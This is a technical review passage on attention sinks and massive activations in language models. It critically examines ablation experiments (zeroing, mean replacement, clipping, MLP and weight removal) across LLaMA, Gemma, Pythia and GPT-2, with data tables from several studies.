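### Outlier features in larger models

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered outlier features while trying to store large language models in 8-bit numbers. A few very large values widen the range that the 8 bits must cover, which leaves little precision for the rest. Models with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, all in six coordinates.

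Setting those coordinates to zero lowered what the paper calls the top-1 attention softmax probability by more than 20%. It also raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 600 to 1,000%, or to seven to eleven times its original value. Zeroing the same number of random features lowered the top-1 probability by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

Unlike the BERT studies, this one measures the change in attention after the edit and compares it with a control. But the top-1 probability is the largest weight in a row of the attention matrix, whichever token receives it, so a 20% fall could have several explanations. A head that gave the first token a weight of 0.95 would still give it 0.76 after a 20% fall, enough to count as a sink at any usual threshold. The figure could also fall if sinks stayed intact while heads that attend to particular words became less selective.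 The random control rules out very little, because deleting a few ordinary values barely changes a token's vector.

The experiment also leaves massive activations largely untested, because the outlier features at this scale are much smaller. They affect about 75% of token positions but are at most about 20 times larger than other coordinates.

### Zeroing and averaging massive activations

Sun and colleagues (2024) set the massive activations to zero in one condition and to their average over 100 sequences in the other. They made this change once per forward pass, in the hidden state where the massive activations first appear, which is the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and of layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. The rest of the computation then ran as normal. They tested the models on three text collections and five question-answering and reasoning tasks. WikiText, the first collection below, consists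 of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unedited | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unedited | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

After at most four activations were zeroed in LLaMA2-7B, or two in LLaMA2-13B, the models did no better than random guessing on the five tasks. Guessing would score about 40%, because three of the tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing the same number of activations near the median magnitude caused no drop in performance.

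All of these numbers measure the quality of the model's output. The paper's attention plots show either unedited models or versions of GPT-2 that the researchers trained to test a different attention formula. None shows LLaMA2 after the massive activations were removed. The evidence for the paper's statement that massive activations "cause attention to be attracted" to their tokens is therefore the comparison of layers before and after the outliers appear, not the zeroing experiment.

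It is tempting to fill the gap by assuming that the model collapsed because it lost its sinks. That may well be right, but the paper's own analysis suggests another way for it to collapse. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. The output of a head at token $k$ then splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{i \le k} A_{k,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} A_{k,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{C}} A_{k,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

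In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the sum over $\mathcal{C}$ is nearly the same for every later token and looks very similar in different texts, so the sink tokens in effect supply a constant that the head adds everywhere. Zeroing the massive activations changes these tokens' value vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ as well as their keys. Even if every head still attended to the first token exactly as before, it would add a different vector to all later tokens, in layer after layer. That alone could ruin the predictions, so we can't tell from an infinite perplexity whether the sink vanished or survived but had the wrong value vectors.

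### Why the mean works as well as the original

Mean ablation leaves a massive value in place, typically changing the larger massive activation by only about 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. Results from the mean condition therefore don't show that massive activations are unimportant.

Even less of the change reaches the attention blocks. The second-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B also varies by about 5.5%, and if it rises and falls with the largest, RMSNorm removes the variation. The sink should therefore stay the same, although Sun and colleagues did not measure the sink.

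Together, the zeroing and averaging results show that the trained model needs large values in these places, but that those values can be the same for every input. Sun and colleagues compare the massive activations to the bias term $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, which doesn't depend on the input $x$. Replacing $b$ with its average changes nothing, but deleting it shifts every output. They found the same contrast in CLIP ViT-L, an image model, where zeroing the two largest massive activations sharply reduced accuracy and averaging them hardly affected it.

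### Models that tolerate the edit

The two LLaMA2 models turn out not to be typical. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the zero and mean edits to a much wider range of models, this time with a beginning-of-sequence marker in front of each text. Setting the massive activations to their means made practically no difference in any model. Setting them to zero had effects that range from none to total collapse:

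| Model | WikiText perplexity, unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
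| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The perplexities of GPT-2 and Phi-2 changed by no more than 0.5%. In one newer model, OLMo-2-7B, the researchers found no massive activations to remove. They report a perplexity of 8,977 for LLaMA2-7B, whereas Sun and colleagues reported an infinite one. The exact size of a collapse therefore probably depends on details such as the marker and shouldn't be given much weight.

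Model size does not predict the effect of the edit. The 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models are almost unaffected, while the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter model rises 25-fold. Whether a model has gated MLPs is a slightly better guide, since most models without them are little affected. There are exceptions, however. Falcon-7B's perplexity rises tenfold even though it has no gated MLPs, and Phi-4 hardly changes despite having them. Owen and colleagues report finding no clear indicator.

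They do note a weak pattern. Removal tends to be most harmful in models like LLaMA2-7B, where the outliers shoot up within the first few layers, stay flat, and drop at the end. In Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps spread over the intermediate layers, and removing them does little. (Gemma-7B, the most extreme case in the table, doesn't fit, because its outliers peak in the last layer.)

Zeroing massive activations may be harmless in some models because later layers can still produce them. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values in one hidden state, at the point where massive activations first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, a single MLP block writes nearly the whole value, so this one edit removes it permanently. OPT and Phi-2, which tolerate the edit, accumulate their outliers gradually over many layers. In such models, the edit removes only what has accumulated so far, and later blocks can add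 the rest. Owen and colleagues describe their edit as effectively eliminating massive activations, but a stable perplexity cannot confirm that the activations did not return.

Earlier results also suggest this. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two BERT coordinates only in the first layer, the loss barely changed, and it grew as they extended the edit to more layers. In GPT-2 large, they disabled the weights through which the MLP blocks of all layers write to chosen coordinates. Disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six together multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. These edits affected every token, and the researchers chose the coordinates because disabling them did the most damage, so the result isn't directly comparable with the harmless edit to GPT-2 by Owen and colleagues. But it shows that a GPT-2 model can depend strongly on a few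 coordinates even if zeroing massive activations in one layer does no harm.

If the massive activations don't regrow, the sink may still survive because the heads can identify the first token from other parts of its vector. Or the sink may disappear and the model may work without it. The first outcome would show that this trained model doesn't need the outliers for its sinks, while the second would suggest that it does. Perplexity is about the same in both. To use these harmless cases as evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations, or that models don't need sinks, one would also need to measure the size of the outliers and the attention the first token receives in every later layer of the same run.

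### Lowering the outliers by degrees

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured sinks in Pythia 410M after clipping the massive activation to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, for different values of $\gamma$. As they lowered $\gamma$, the sinks tended to weaken, but not steadily. They describe the sinks as "less predictable" than the other outcome they measured, and suspect this is partly due to how they calculate the sink score.

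The other outcome is compression, the extent to which the vectors of all tokens in a text lie along a few directions. The paper measures it by stacking the vectors into a matrix and calculating how the matrix's total squared size divides among perpendicular directions. The entropy of those shares is low when one direction dominates, so low entropy means strong compression. The paper contradicts itself about the result. A figure caption associates smaller massive activations with more compression, but according to the main text the entropy rises, which means less compression. The main text is almost certainly right, because it agrees with a theorem in the same paper and with another experiment there, in which preventing the outlier from forming kept the entropy high.

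The theorem also helps to explain why compression might respond to clipping more regularly than sinks do. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, and $c = M/R$. In its simpler form, the theorem says that the largest direction's share of the total is at least

$$\frac{c}{c+1}.$$

The share depends on the actual length of the first token's vector, which clipping reduces. An attention block receives a normalised vector, and normalisation removes much of that reduction.

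Suppose a text has 64 tokens and every ordinary coordinate has a magnitude of 0.2. With the LLaMA2-7B outliers from the previous section, 2,557 and −1,507 on the first token, $c$ is about 850, and one direction must hold at least 99.9% of the total. If both outliers shrink by a factor of 100, $c$ falls to about 0.1 and the guaranteed share to 9%. But after RMSNorm, the larger outlier falls only from about 55 to 51. Clipping this strong could therefore remove most of the compression while leaving the input to attention nearly intact. Sinks would weaken only under a much tighter cap, and that cap might differ between heads.

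Given this calculation, an irregular decline is not strong evidence that the outliers have no causal role, though the calculation doesn't predict the shape of the curve for Pythia 410M, which is a different model. The threshold in the sink rate is another source of irregularity.

The downward trend is evidence that the size of the massive activation contributes to the sinks in this model. It is better evidence than the perplexity tables because the researchers measured the sinks directly, but it comes from one small model and the researchers claim only a general trend. Clipping one very large entry in the first token's vector also enlarges the other coordinates after normalisation and, if there are several outliers, can change the ratio between them. Any of these changes could weaken the sink.

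## What happens when the component that writes the outliers is disabled?

Setting an outlier to zero leaves the block that wrote it intact, and in some models later blocks may write the value again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead stopped the outlier from forming by removing the output of early MLP blocks at the first token, then measured the sinks. The sinks disappeared in LLaMA3 8B but not in Pythia 410M. Other researchers have disabled much smaller parts of the MLP, down to a single weight, but they measured the model's performance, not its attention.

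### Dropping the MLP output at the first token

Normally each layer adds an attention output and then an MLP output to the first token's vector. The ablation keeps the attention output and drops the MLP output:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} \leftarrow \mathbf{x}_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{BOS}}).$$

The MLP still runs on all other tokens, and all weights keep their trained values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues chose the layers where they saw massive activations emerge. Counting from 0, these were layer 0 in LLaMA3 8B, layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M.

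With the component disabled in LLaMA3 8B, the norm of the first token's vector stayed within twice that of other tokens, instead of being at least 100 times larger. The share of heads with a sink on the first token, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, was 0.0 throughout the network. Compression also disappeared, as the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

This is a much more direct result than a rise in perplexity. The sink rate's threshold is also less of a concern than usual, because a small change in attention could cause such a complete drop only if nearly every head had started just above 0.3.

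However, the sink rate covers only the first token, and a sink can move. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports such a move in Mistral-7B. Without a beginning-of-sequence marker, the massive activations were on the first period. Adding the marker at the start of the text moved them from the period to the marker. Removing the outlier from the first token could conceivably have the opposite effect and let another token become the sink.

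The entropy measurement makes it unlikely that a new outlier formed on another token in LLaMA3 8B. The theorem linking a dominant vector to compression applies to any token, so a new outlier of the usual size should have lowered the entropy again. Heads could still have converged on a token without an outlier. The paper's measure of how unevenly attention is spread over all tokens could detect that, but the paper reports the ablation's result as the first token's sink rate.

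This ablation doesn't target all sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, describes sinks that specific middle-layer MLP blocks produce on tokens other than the first. A measurement at the first token can't show what happens to these sinks.

### Did the ablation remove the block that writes the outlier?

Oh and colleagues examined the outputs of the early blocks in Llama-3-8B one by one and found that the MLP of layer 2, counting from 1, produces the massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated layer 1 by the same count.

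A comparison with another model suggests that the mismatch is real and not just a difference in numbering. Sun and colleagues (2026) list the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers as the blocks that write the outliers in Qwen2.5 7B. Counting from 0, those are layers 3 and 4, the same two that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated in the closely related Qwen2 7B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore probably count from 0, which would make their layer 0 in LLaMA3 8B the first layer, before the one that writes the outlier.

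If so, the second layer's MLP still ran on the first token but no longer received the input that triggers it. This fits the quadratic amplifier described earlier, which produces an extreme output only if its input points in a particular direction. It also makes the ablation less specific, because the first token lost everything that the first MLP normally writes, which changed the input to every later block.

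The first MLP might write a feature that triggers the outlier and that attention heads also use directly to recognise the first token. If so, removing that MLP's output would eliminate both the outlier and the sink, even if the outlier did nothing to produce the sink. Removing the second layer's MLP output instead would be a better test because it would leave that feature in place.

### The exception in Pythia 410M

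Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write in the main text that similar results hold across models, but they qualify this in the appendix. Removing the massive activations ended compression in all three models but did not remove the sinks in Pythia 410M. The appendix lists no such exception for Qwen2 7B, which implies that its sinks disappeared or at least weakened considerably.

Both models write their massive activations in more than one stage. Ablating any single stage only partly reduced compression, and ablating all of them eliminated it. An experimenter who disabled just one MLP in such a model could therefore mistake an incomplete ablation for evidence that the outlier doesn't matter. In Pythia 410M, sinks persisted after all three layers were ablated, which makes that result more informative.

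If the outliers were gone, this result shows that Pythia 410M doesn't need them for its sinks. But the loss of compression doesn't establish that they were gone, because an outlier can be too small to cause much compression and still dominate the first token's normalised vector, as in the clipping example.

Dropping three MLP outputs may well have left no outlier of that size. Checking this would require measuring the largest coordinates of the first token in each later layer.

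Clipping the massive activation in the same model tended to weaken the sinks. The two results are compatible if the outlier strengthens the sinks in Pythia 410M but is not their only source. By layer 5, five layers have processed the first token differently from the others, so heads could recognise it from what those layers wrote. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the "many architectural differences" between the models might explain the exception, but they don't identify which one matters. It may be that Pythia has no gated MLPs. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations also does little harm to most models without gated MLPs.

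Gemma 7B is a different sort of exception because it has no early MLP that writes the outliers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the large norms at the start of the model to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the first block runs. A write-side test in Gemma 7B would have to change the embeddings or stop the other tokens' norms from shrinking afterwards.

### What else the ablation removes

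The ablation deletes the MLP's entire output at the first token, so the sink might have depended on something other than the outlier values.

Ablating the MLP that writes the outlier also removes everything else that MLP writes to the token. Losing this other output should have little effect on the sink, because when the outlier is present, RMSNorm shrinks the token's other coordinates to almost nothing.

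This argument ignores the learned gains, which can enlarge particular coordinates after normalisation. Shi and colleagues weakened sinks by masking the coordinates with the largest gains. The argument also fails for LLaMA3 8B if the first layer's MLP does not write the outlier, because the second layer would then read that MLP's output before any outlier had shrunk it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by deleting only the outlier coordinates from the MLP's output in one run and everything except those coordinates in another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report neither edit, nor the control of dropping an unrelated early MLP's output at the first token. Their only intervention that targets the outlier values alone is the clipping in Pythia 410M.

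In Pythia, the sinks remained when the first token lost the output of three MLP blocks, so such a loss doesn't destroy sinks in every model. This is only a partial control, because LLaMA3 8B may be more fragile, especially to an edit in its first layer.

### From a whole block to a few weights

A more specific approach is to disable only the weights that produce the outlier. The value that an MLP writes to coordinate $k$ is a sum over its intermediate units:

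$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, a_i(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}), \qquad a_i(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}),$$

where $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are row $i$ of the gate and up matrices. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the whole sum for every coordinate, but only at the first token. Setting $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ to zero silences unit $i$ in every coordinate, and setting the single entry $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}$ to zero stops that unit from writing to coordinate $k$. Both of these weight edits affect every token.

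A single entry can matter because the terms in the sum differ so much in size. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in the blocks that write the outliers, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ contains unusually large entries for the outlier coordinates. The gate and up rows of the corresponding units are nearly parallel, so the product of their dot products with the input behaves much like a square.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such an entry a super weight. When they removed it, the model's performance collapsed. In another run, they removed it but restored the extreme activation it normally produces. This rescue experiment, described earlier, recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must contribute something beyond that activation, for instance through its effect on other tokens.

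Yu and colleagues judged the rescue by the model's output and did not measure attention. The restored activation might have brought the sinks back only partly, or it might have done so completely, with the remaining loss due to something else. Measuring the sink rate in the same three conditions (intact, weight removed, activation restored) would distinguish these cases.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal in ten models. It confirmed that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but found that zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were larger than those in OLMo-1B (magnitude 1.20 versus 0.83), so a weight's size alone doesn't predict its importance.

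That is weak evidence that the two tolerant models don't need their outliers. The researchers chose the weights by magnitude, and a model's largest weight may not be the one that writes its outlier. They again measured perplexity and performance on two question-answering and reasoning tests, but not attention.

### Removing the outlier's weights or everything else

Oh and colleagues gave a model the beginning-of-sequence marker and found the intermediate units with the largest values in the layer where massive activations arise. They called the gate and up rows of those units "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, the top five units have 40,960 of these weights, or about 0.0005% of the model.

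They then set the five pairs of rows to zero. In a separate edit, they kept those five pairs and set all the other rows in the same two matrices to zero. Accuracy is the mean over the five tasks that Sun and colleagues used in 2024, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Edit to the gate and up rows | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 5.75 | 73.0% |
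| Llama-3-8B | top five set to zero | 104.57 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | only top five kept | 10.15 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | none | 2.68 | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | top five set to zero | 11,136 | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | only top five kept | 3.47 | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | none | 1.41 | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | top five set to zero | 1,786 | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | only top five kept | 2.47 | 76.4% |

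These two edits come close to providing the control that the MLP ablation lacks. Zeroing the top five rows removes most of what produces the outlier and leaves the rest of the block working. Keeping only those rows should preserve most of the outlier while deleting nearly everything else the block computes, for all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first edit lowered accuracy by 33.6 percentage points and the second by 2. The block's contribution to accuracy therefore comes mostly from a few units.

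The separation is less clear in Llama-3-70B, which lost more than 20 points when only the top five rows remained. Oh and colleagues found that models of 70 billion parameters or more needed about 30 rows to maintain their performance, while Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters nearly maintained theirs with one.

They did not measure attention after either edit, so the experiment doesn't test the reasonable expectation that sinks survive when the top rows remain and disappear when those rows are zero. Their attention maps show intact models, where sinks appear in the layers after the one with the massive weights. As with zeroing the activations directly, the model could fail even if its sinks remained.

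### Models that tolerate the loss of these weights

Setting the massive weights to zero did not seriously harm Phi-3-medium or the Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2's performance did not drop noticeably even when Oh and colleagues zeroed the entire gate and up matrices of the chosen layer.

Gemma-2 normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, and its large values grow over many layers instead of appearing in one. Disabling a single MLP may therefore remove only a small part of the outlier. This could help explain why Gemma-2's accuracy is robust to this ablation, even though Owen and colleagues increased the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B more than twelvefold by zeroing the massive activations themselves. The two results are not strictly comparable, because accuracy and perplexity are different measures. Phi-3 models also add to their outliers in a few later layers.

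Oh and colleagues report that the Gemma-2 family has no attention sinks, but the results in their appendix vary with model size and the presence of a beginning-of-sequence marker. Without the marker, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models had neither massive activations nor sinks. With it, massive activations appeared on the marker, but the models gave much more attention to recent tokens than models with ordinary sinks do. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a marker at the start of the text produced both massive activations and sinks. The smaller models suggest that an outlier can be present without attracting the usual share of attention, although these results are averages over heads, and some individual heads may still have sinks.

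A model can also become tolerant after a short period of further training. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps with adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In one condition, they randomly zeroed entries of the massive weights during training, with a probability that started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. After training, they zeroed the top three pairs of rows in each model. With a type of adapter called DoRA, this reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 40.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 76.4% to 72.7% after training with random removals. With the more common LoRA adapters, the random removals gave much weaker protection, and accuracy still fell to 47.7%.

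The DoRA result shows that a model's dependence on particular outlier-producing weights can change. It doesn't show that the model learned to work without outliers, because the adapters covered all the linear layers, including those in the MLP that normally writes the massive activations. They could have learned to write the same values in a different way. Or the outliers could have stayed small while the heads formed sinks by another mechanism or stopped forming them. Oh and colleagues measured only task performance after the attack, which cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

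## Does attention read the sink from the outlier coordinates?

The edits so far changed the first token's vector. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues left that vector intact but kept the outlier coordinates out of the attention heads' key computation. About two thirds of the attention to the first token remained.

### How GPT-2's scores favour the first token

They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It differs from the Llama models in two ways that matter here. Before the first layer, it adds a learned vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the token's embedding $e_i$, and each head adds learned biases, $b_Q$ and $b_K$, to its queries and keys. If $x_i$ is token $i$'s vector at some layer, the raw score that a head computes for token $i$ attending to token $j$ has four terms:

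$$s_{i \to j} = \underbrace{(x_i W_q)(x_j W_k)^\top}_{\text{content match}} + \underbrace{(x_i W_q)\, b_K^\top}_{\text{same for every } j} + \underbrace{b_Q (x_j W_k)^\top}_{\text{shift } \Delta_j} + \underbrace{b_Q b_K^\top}_{\text{constant}} .$$

The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row, so terms that are the same for every $j$ have no effect. The remaining terms are the content match, which depends on both tokens, and the shift $\Delta_j$, which depends only on the token receiving attention. A token with a large shift therefore attracts attention from every later token.

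The shift is itself a sum over coordinates:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_d x_{j,d}\,(b_Q \cdot w_d),$$

where $w_d$ is the row of the key matrix that multiplies coordinate $d$. A coordinate adds a lot to the shift only if the token has a large value there and the query bias also lines up with that row. For GPT-2's first token, both conditions hold at the same few coordinates.

The large values come from the position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding of position $i$ as its position vector plus the first MLP block's response to that vector:

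$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i).$$

For the first position, three coordinates of this signal (138, 378 and 447) lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, $b_Q \cdot w_d$ is also largest in magnitude at those coordinates.

The definition is an approximation, because the MLP never receives a position vector on its own. To check it, the researchers computed the first MLP's output for each token with and without its position vector and compared the difference with $\mathrm{EPE}_i$. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the similarity at the first position fell to 0.76. The signal is therefore a good but inexact description of what the first layer outputs.

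Jack Dial had already tracked the largest of these coordinates, 447, in *the curious case of the bos token*, a 2025 LessWrong post. According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, Dial found that the coordinate grows in an early MLP and that later queries tend to align with the key weights that read it. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace this alignment to the query bias, $b_Q$. The key that a head computes from $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ mostly has a high positive cosine similarity with $b_Q$, while the keys computed from other positions' signals have a negative one.

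### Cutting the circuit in different places

To find out whether the sink depends on these parts, Ran-Milo and colleagues edited the model in nine ways and ran every version on 300 texts. A third of the texts came from film reviews, a third from school mathematics problems and a third from programming problems, and the researchers cut all of them to 40 tokens. The outcome is the average attention that tokens 21 to 40 give to the first token in layers 4 to 11. If these tokens spread their attention evenly over everything they can see, the average would be

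$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=21}^{40}\frac{1}{i} \approx 0.034 .$$

The last column of the table divides each result by this even share.

| Edit | Attention to first token | Share of baseline | Multiple of even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% | 16.5 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% | 7.4 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% | 1.0 |
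| Raw position vectors of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% | 16.4 |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% | 16.5 |
| All MLP blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% | 8.3 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% | 2.9 |
| Key weights for the three outlier coordinates set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% | 10.8 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100% | 16.5 |

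The sink depends heavily on the first token's position vector and hardly at all on the word itself. Zeroing the word's embedding changes almost nothing, but replacing the position vector with the second position's leaves the first token with only half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The first token is still the only one that can attend to nothing but itself, so the causal mask alone doesn't produce a sink in this trained model. Attention probably falls below an even share because the second position's signal aligns negatively with the query bias.

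The harmless swap of the raw position vectors seems to contradict this, but it takes place after the first MLP has run. Both swaps edit the MLP's outputs, $m_1$ and $m_2$, for the first two tokens. If $\hat{u}_1$ and $\hat{u}_2$ are the unit directions to be exchanged, the edit is

$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha \hat{u}_1 + \alpha \hat{u}_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha \hat{u}_1 - \alpha \hat{u}_2, \qquad \alpha = m_1 \cdot \hat{u}_1 .$$

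The raw swap uses the directions of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The MLP has already converted $p_1$ into the outliers by this stage, so exchanging what is left of the raw vectors can't affect them. The edit may also be very small, because $\alpha$ measures only how much of the MLP's output still points along $p_1$.

Swapping the processed signals is more informative because it gives the first token a component of the same length in a different direction, which comes close to the control that matches the outlier's magnitude. Attention to the first token still falls to an even share, so a very long vector is not enough to make a token a sink in GPT-2, and its direction also matters.

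However, the swap may overstate how much the sink needs the original signal. The second position's signal aligns negatively with the query bias, so a large amount of it should push attention away. The run without MLP blocks also suggests that the swap overstates this need. In that run, the first token never receives the MLP's contribution to the signal, yet it keeps 0.283 of the attention, compared with 0.035 after the swap. This comparison is rough, because skipping every MLP disrupts much more than the position signal.

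The edit also gives the second token an unusual vector. It subtracts $\alpha \hat{u}_2$ from that token, although $\alpha$ comes from the first token, where the signal is far larger. The second token therefore probably has a large component pointing away from its own position signal, in addition to the first token's signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that the processed signal controls where the sink is, but their averages cover only attention to the first token, so the fall to 0.035 shows that the sink left that token but not how much of it moved to the second.

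### How much of the sink runs through three coordinates?

Setting the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 to zero cannot change the first token's vector in any layer, because that token always attends to itself with weight 1, whatever its key is. Its outliers and value vectors therefore stay the same. Setting the query biases to zero also leaves them unchanged. Both edits make the sink much weaker while the outlier is intact, which confirms that the outlier attracts attention only in combination with the weights that read it.

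Removing three random coordinates from the keys does no harm but, as noted earlier, this is a weak control.

The three outlier coordinates contribute to the sink, but most of it remains without them. The first token still receives 0.367 of the attention, almost eleven times an even share. The drop of about a third in attention weight may overstate the coordinates' role, because attention weights do not change in proportion to scores. For example, suppose a query sees 29 tokens besides the first, and a head gives them all the same score. The head must score the first token about 3.6 higher than the others to give it a weight of 0.563, and about 2.8 higher to give it 0.367. If all heads were like this one, cutting the outlier coordinates would remove less than a quarter of the first token's lead in score.

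An average over heads can hide differences between them. The same fall would result if about a third of the sink heads lost their sinks completely and the others were unaffected. The outlier coordinates would then be necessary for the sink in some heads and irrelevant in the rest. Comparing each head's sink score before and after the edit would show whether this happened.

Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the remaining sink to secondary contributors that they have not identified. One candidate is the rest of the first position's signal. Replacing the position vector removes the sink entirely, but cutting three of the signal's coordinates does not, so attention to the first token may depend on smaller values spread over many other coordinates.

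The outlier itself is another candidate, because it shrinks the token's other coordinates during normalisation. This could leave the first token with a nearly neutral score once the key projection omits the outlier, as in the LLaMA2-7B example. In GPT-2, the other tokens may well score lower, because their position signals align negatively with the query bias.

These explanations predict different results from deleting the three values in the first token's vector before LayerNorm. The deletion makes the smaller coordinates grow after normalisation. If heads use those coordinates, the sink should survive or even strengthen, but if the sink depends on the outliers keeping them small, it should weaken further.

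Zeroing the query biases reduces the sink to 0.251, a larger drop than cutting the outlier coordinates causes. Zeroing the biases removes the whole shift but keeps the content match, so the content match alone must still favour the first token. Cutting the outlier coordinates removes them from both the shift and the content match. Its smaller effect suggests that much of the shift doesn't depend on keys reading those three coordinates. Either other coordinates of the first token contribute to the shift, or the bias works partly by lowering the other tokens' scores.

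### Other architectures build the sink differently

Llama models form sinks without query biases or learned position vectors, so they cannot be using this exact circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single part of the circuit is necessary, because sinks also form in models that lack one part or another. They suggest that training builds an equivalent mechanism from whatever components the architecture has. For example, if some feature has the same value on every token, the part of the query matrix that multiplies it adds the same vector to every query, as a bias would.

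This argument shows that the query bias, the MLP's processing of the position vector, and the particular structure of GPT-2's key weights are each dispensable. A Llama model replaces all three and still has massive activations, so the comparison shows that models can produce the outlier in different ways, but not that they can do without it. It also doesn't show that a single model could lack all three parts at once, since the evidence for each comes from a different architecture.

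*How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another such route, in which the sink at the first position arises because the causal mask makes that position the only one with nothing before it. A circuit in the first two layers uses this difference to give the first token a fixed vector, again with a very large norm. The mechanism moves during training. It first appears in deeper layers, then spreads among early positions in shallow layers, and finally concentrates in the first two layers. In GPT-2, removing all position vectors leaves the first token with nearly three times an even share of attention, and the causal mask is a plausible source of what remains.

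### Masking coordinates at the attention input

Shi and colleagues masked the first token's activations in the coordinates that have the largest RMSNorm gains. Like the edit to GPT-2's key weights, this intervenes where attention reads that token, but in larger models and on many more coordinates. The mask also changes the token's query and value, while the GPT-2 edit changes only the key.

RMSNorm gains enlarge some coordinates, so the researchers expected the mask to suppress the dominant ones, but their task scores suggest that it mostly misses the outliers. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, for a version of Qwen3-4B that they had fine-tuned on instructions.

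| Coordinates masked in the first token's attention input | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| 10% with the largest gains | 87.5% |
| 70% with the largest gains | 86.3% |
| 10% at random | 57.5% |
| 10% with the largest activations | 29.1% |
| All | 29.7% |

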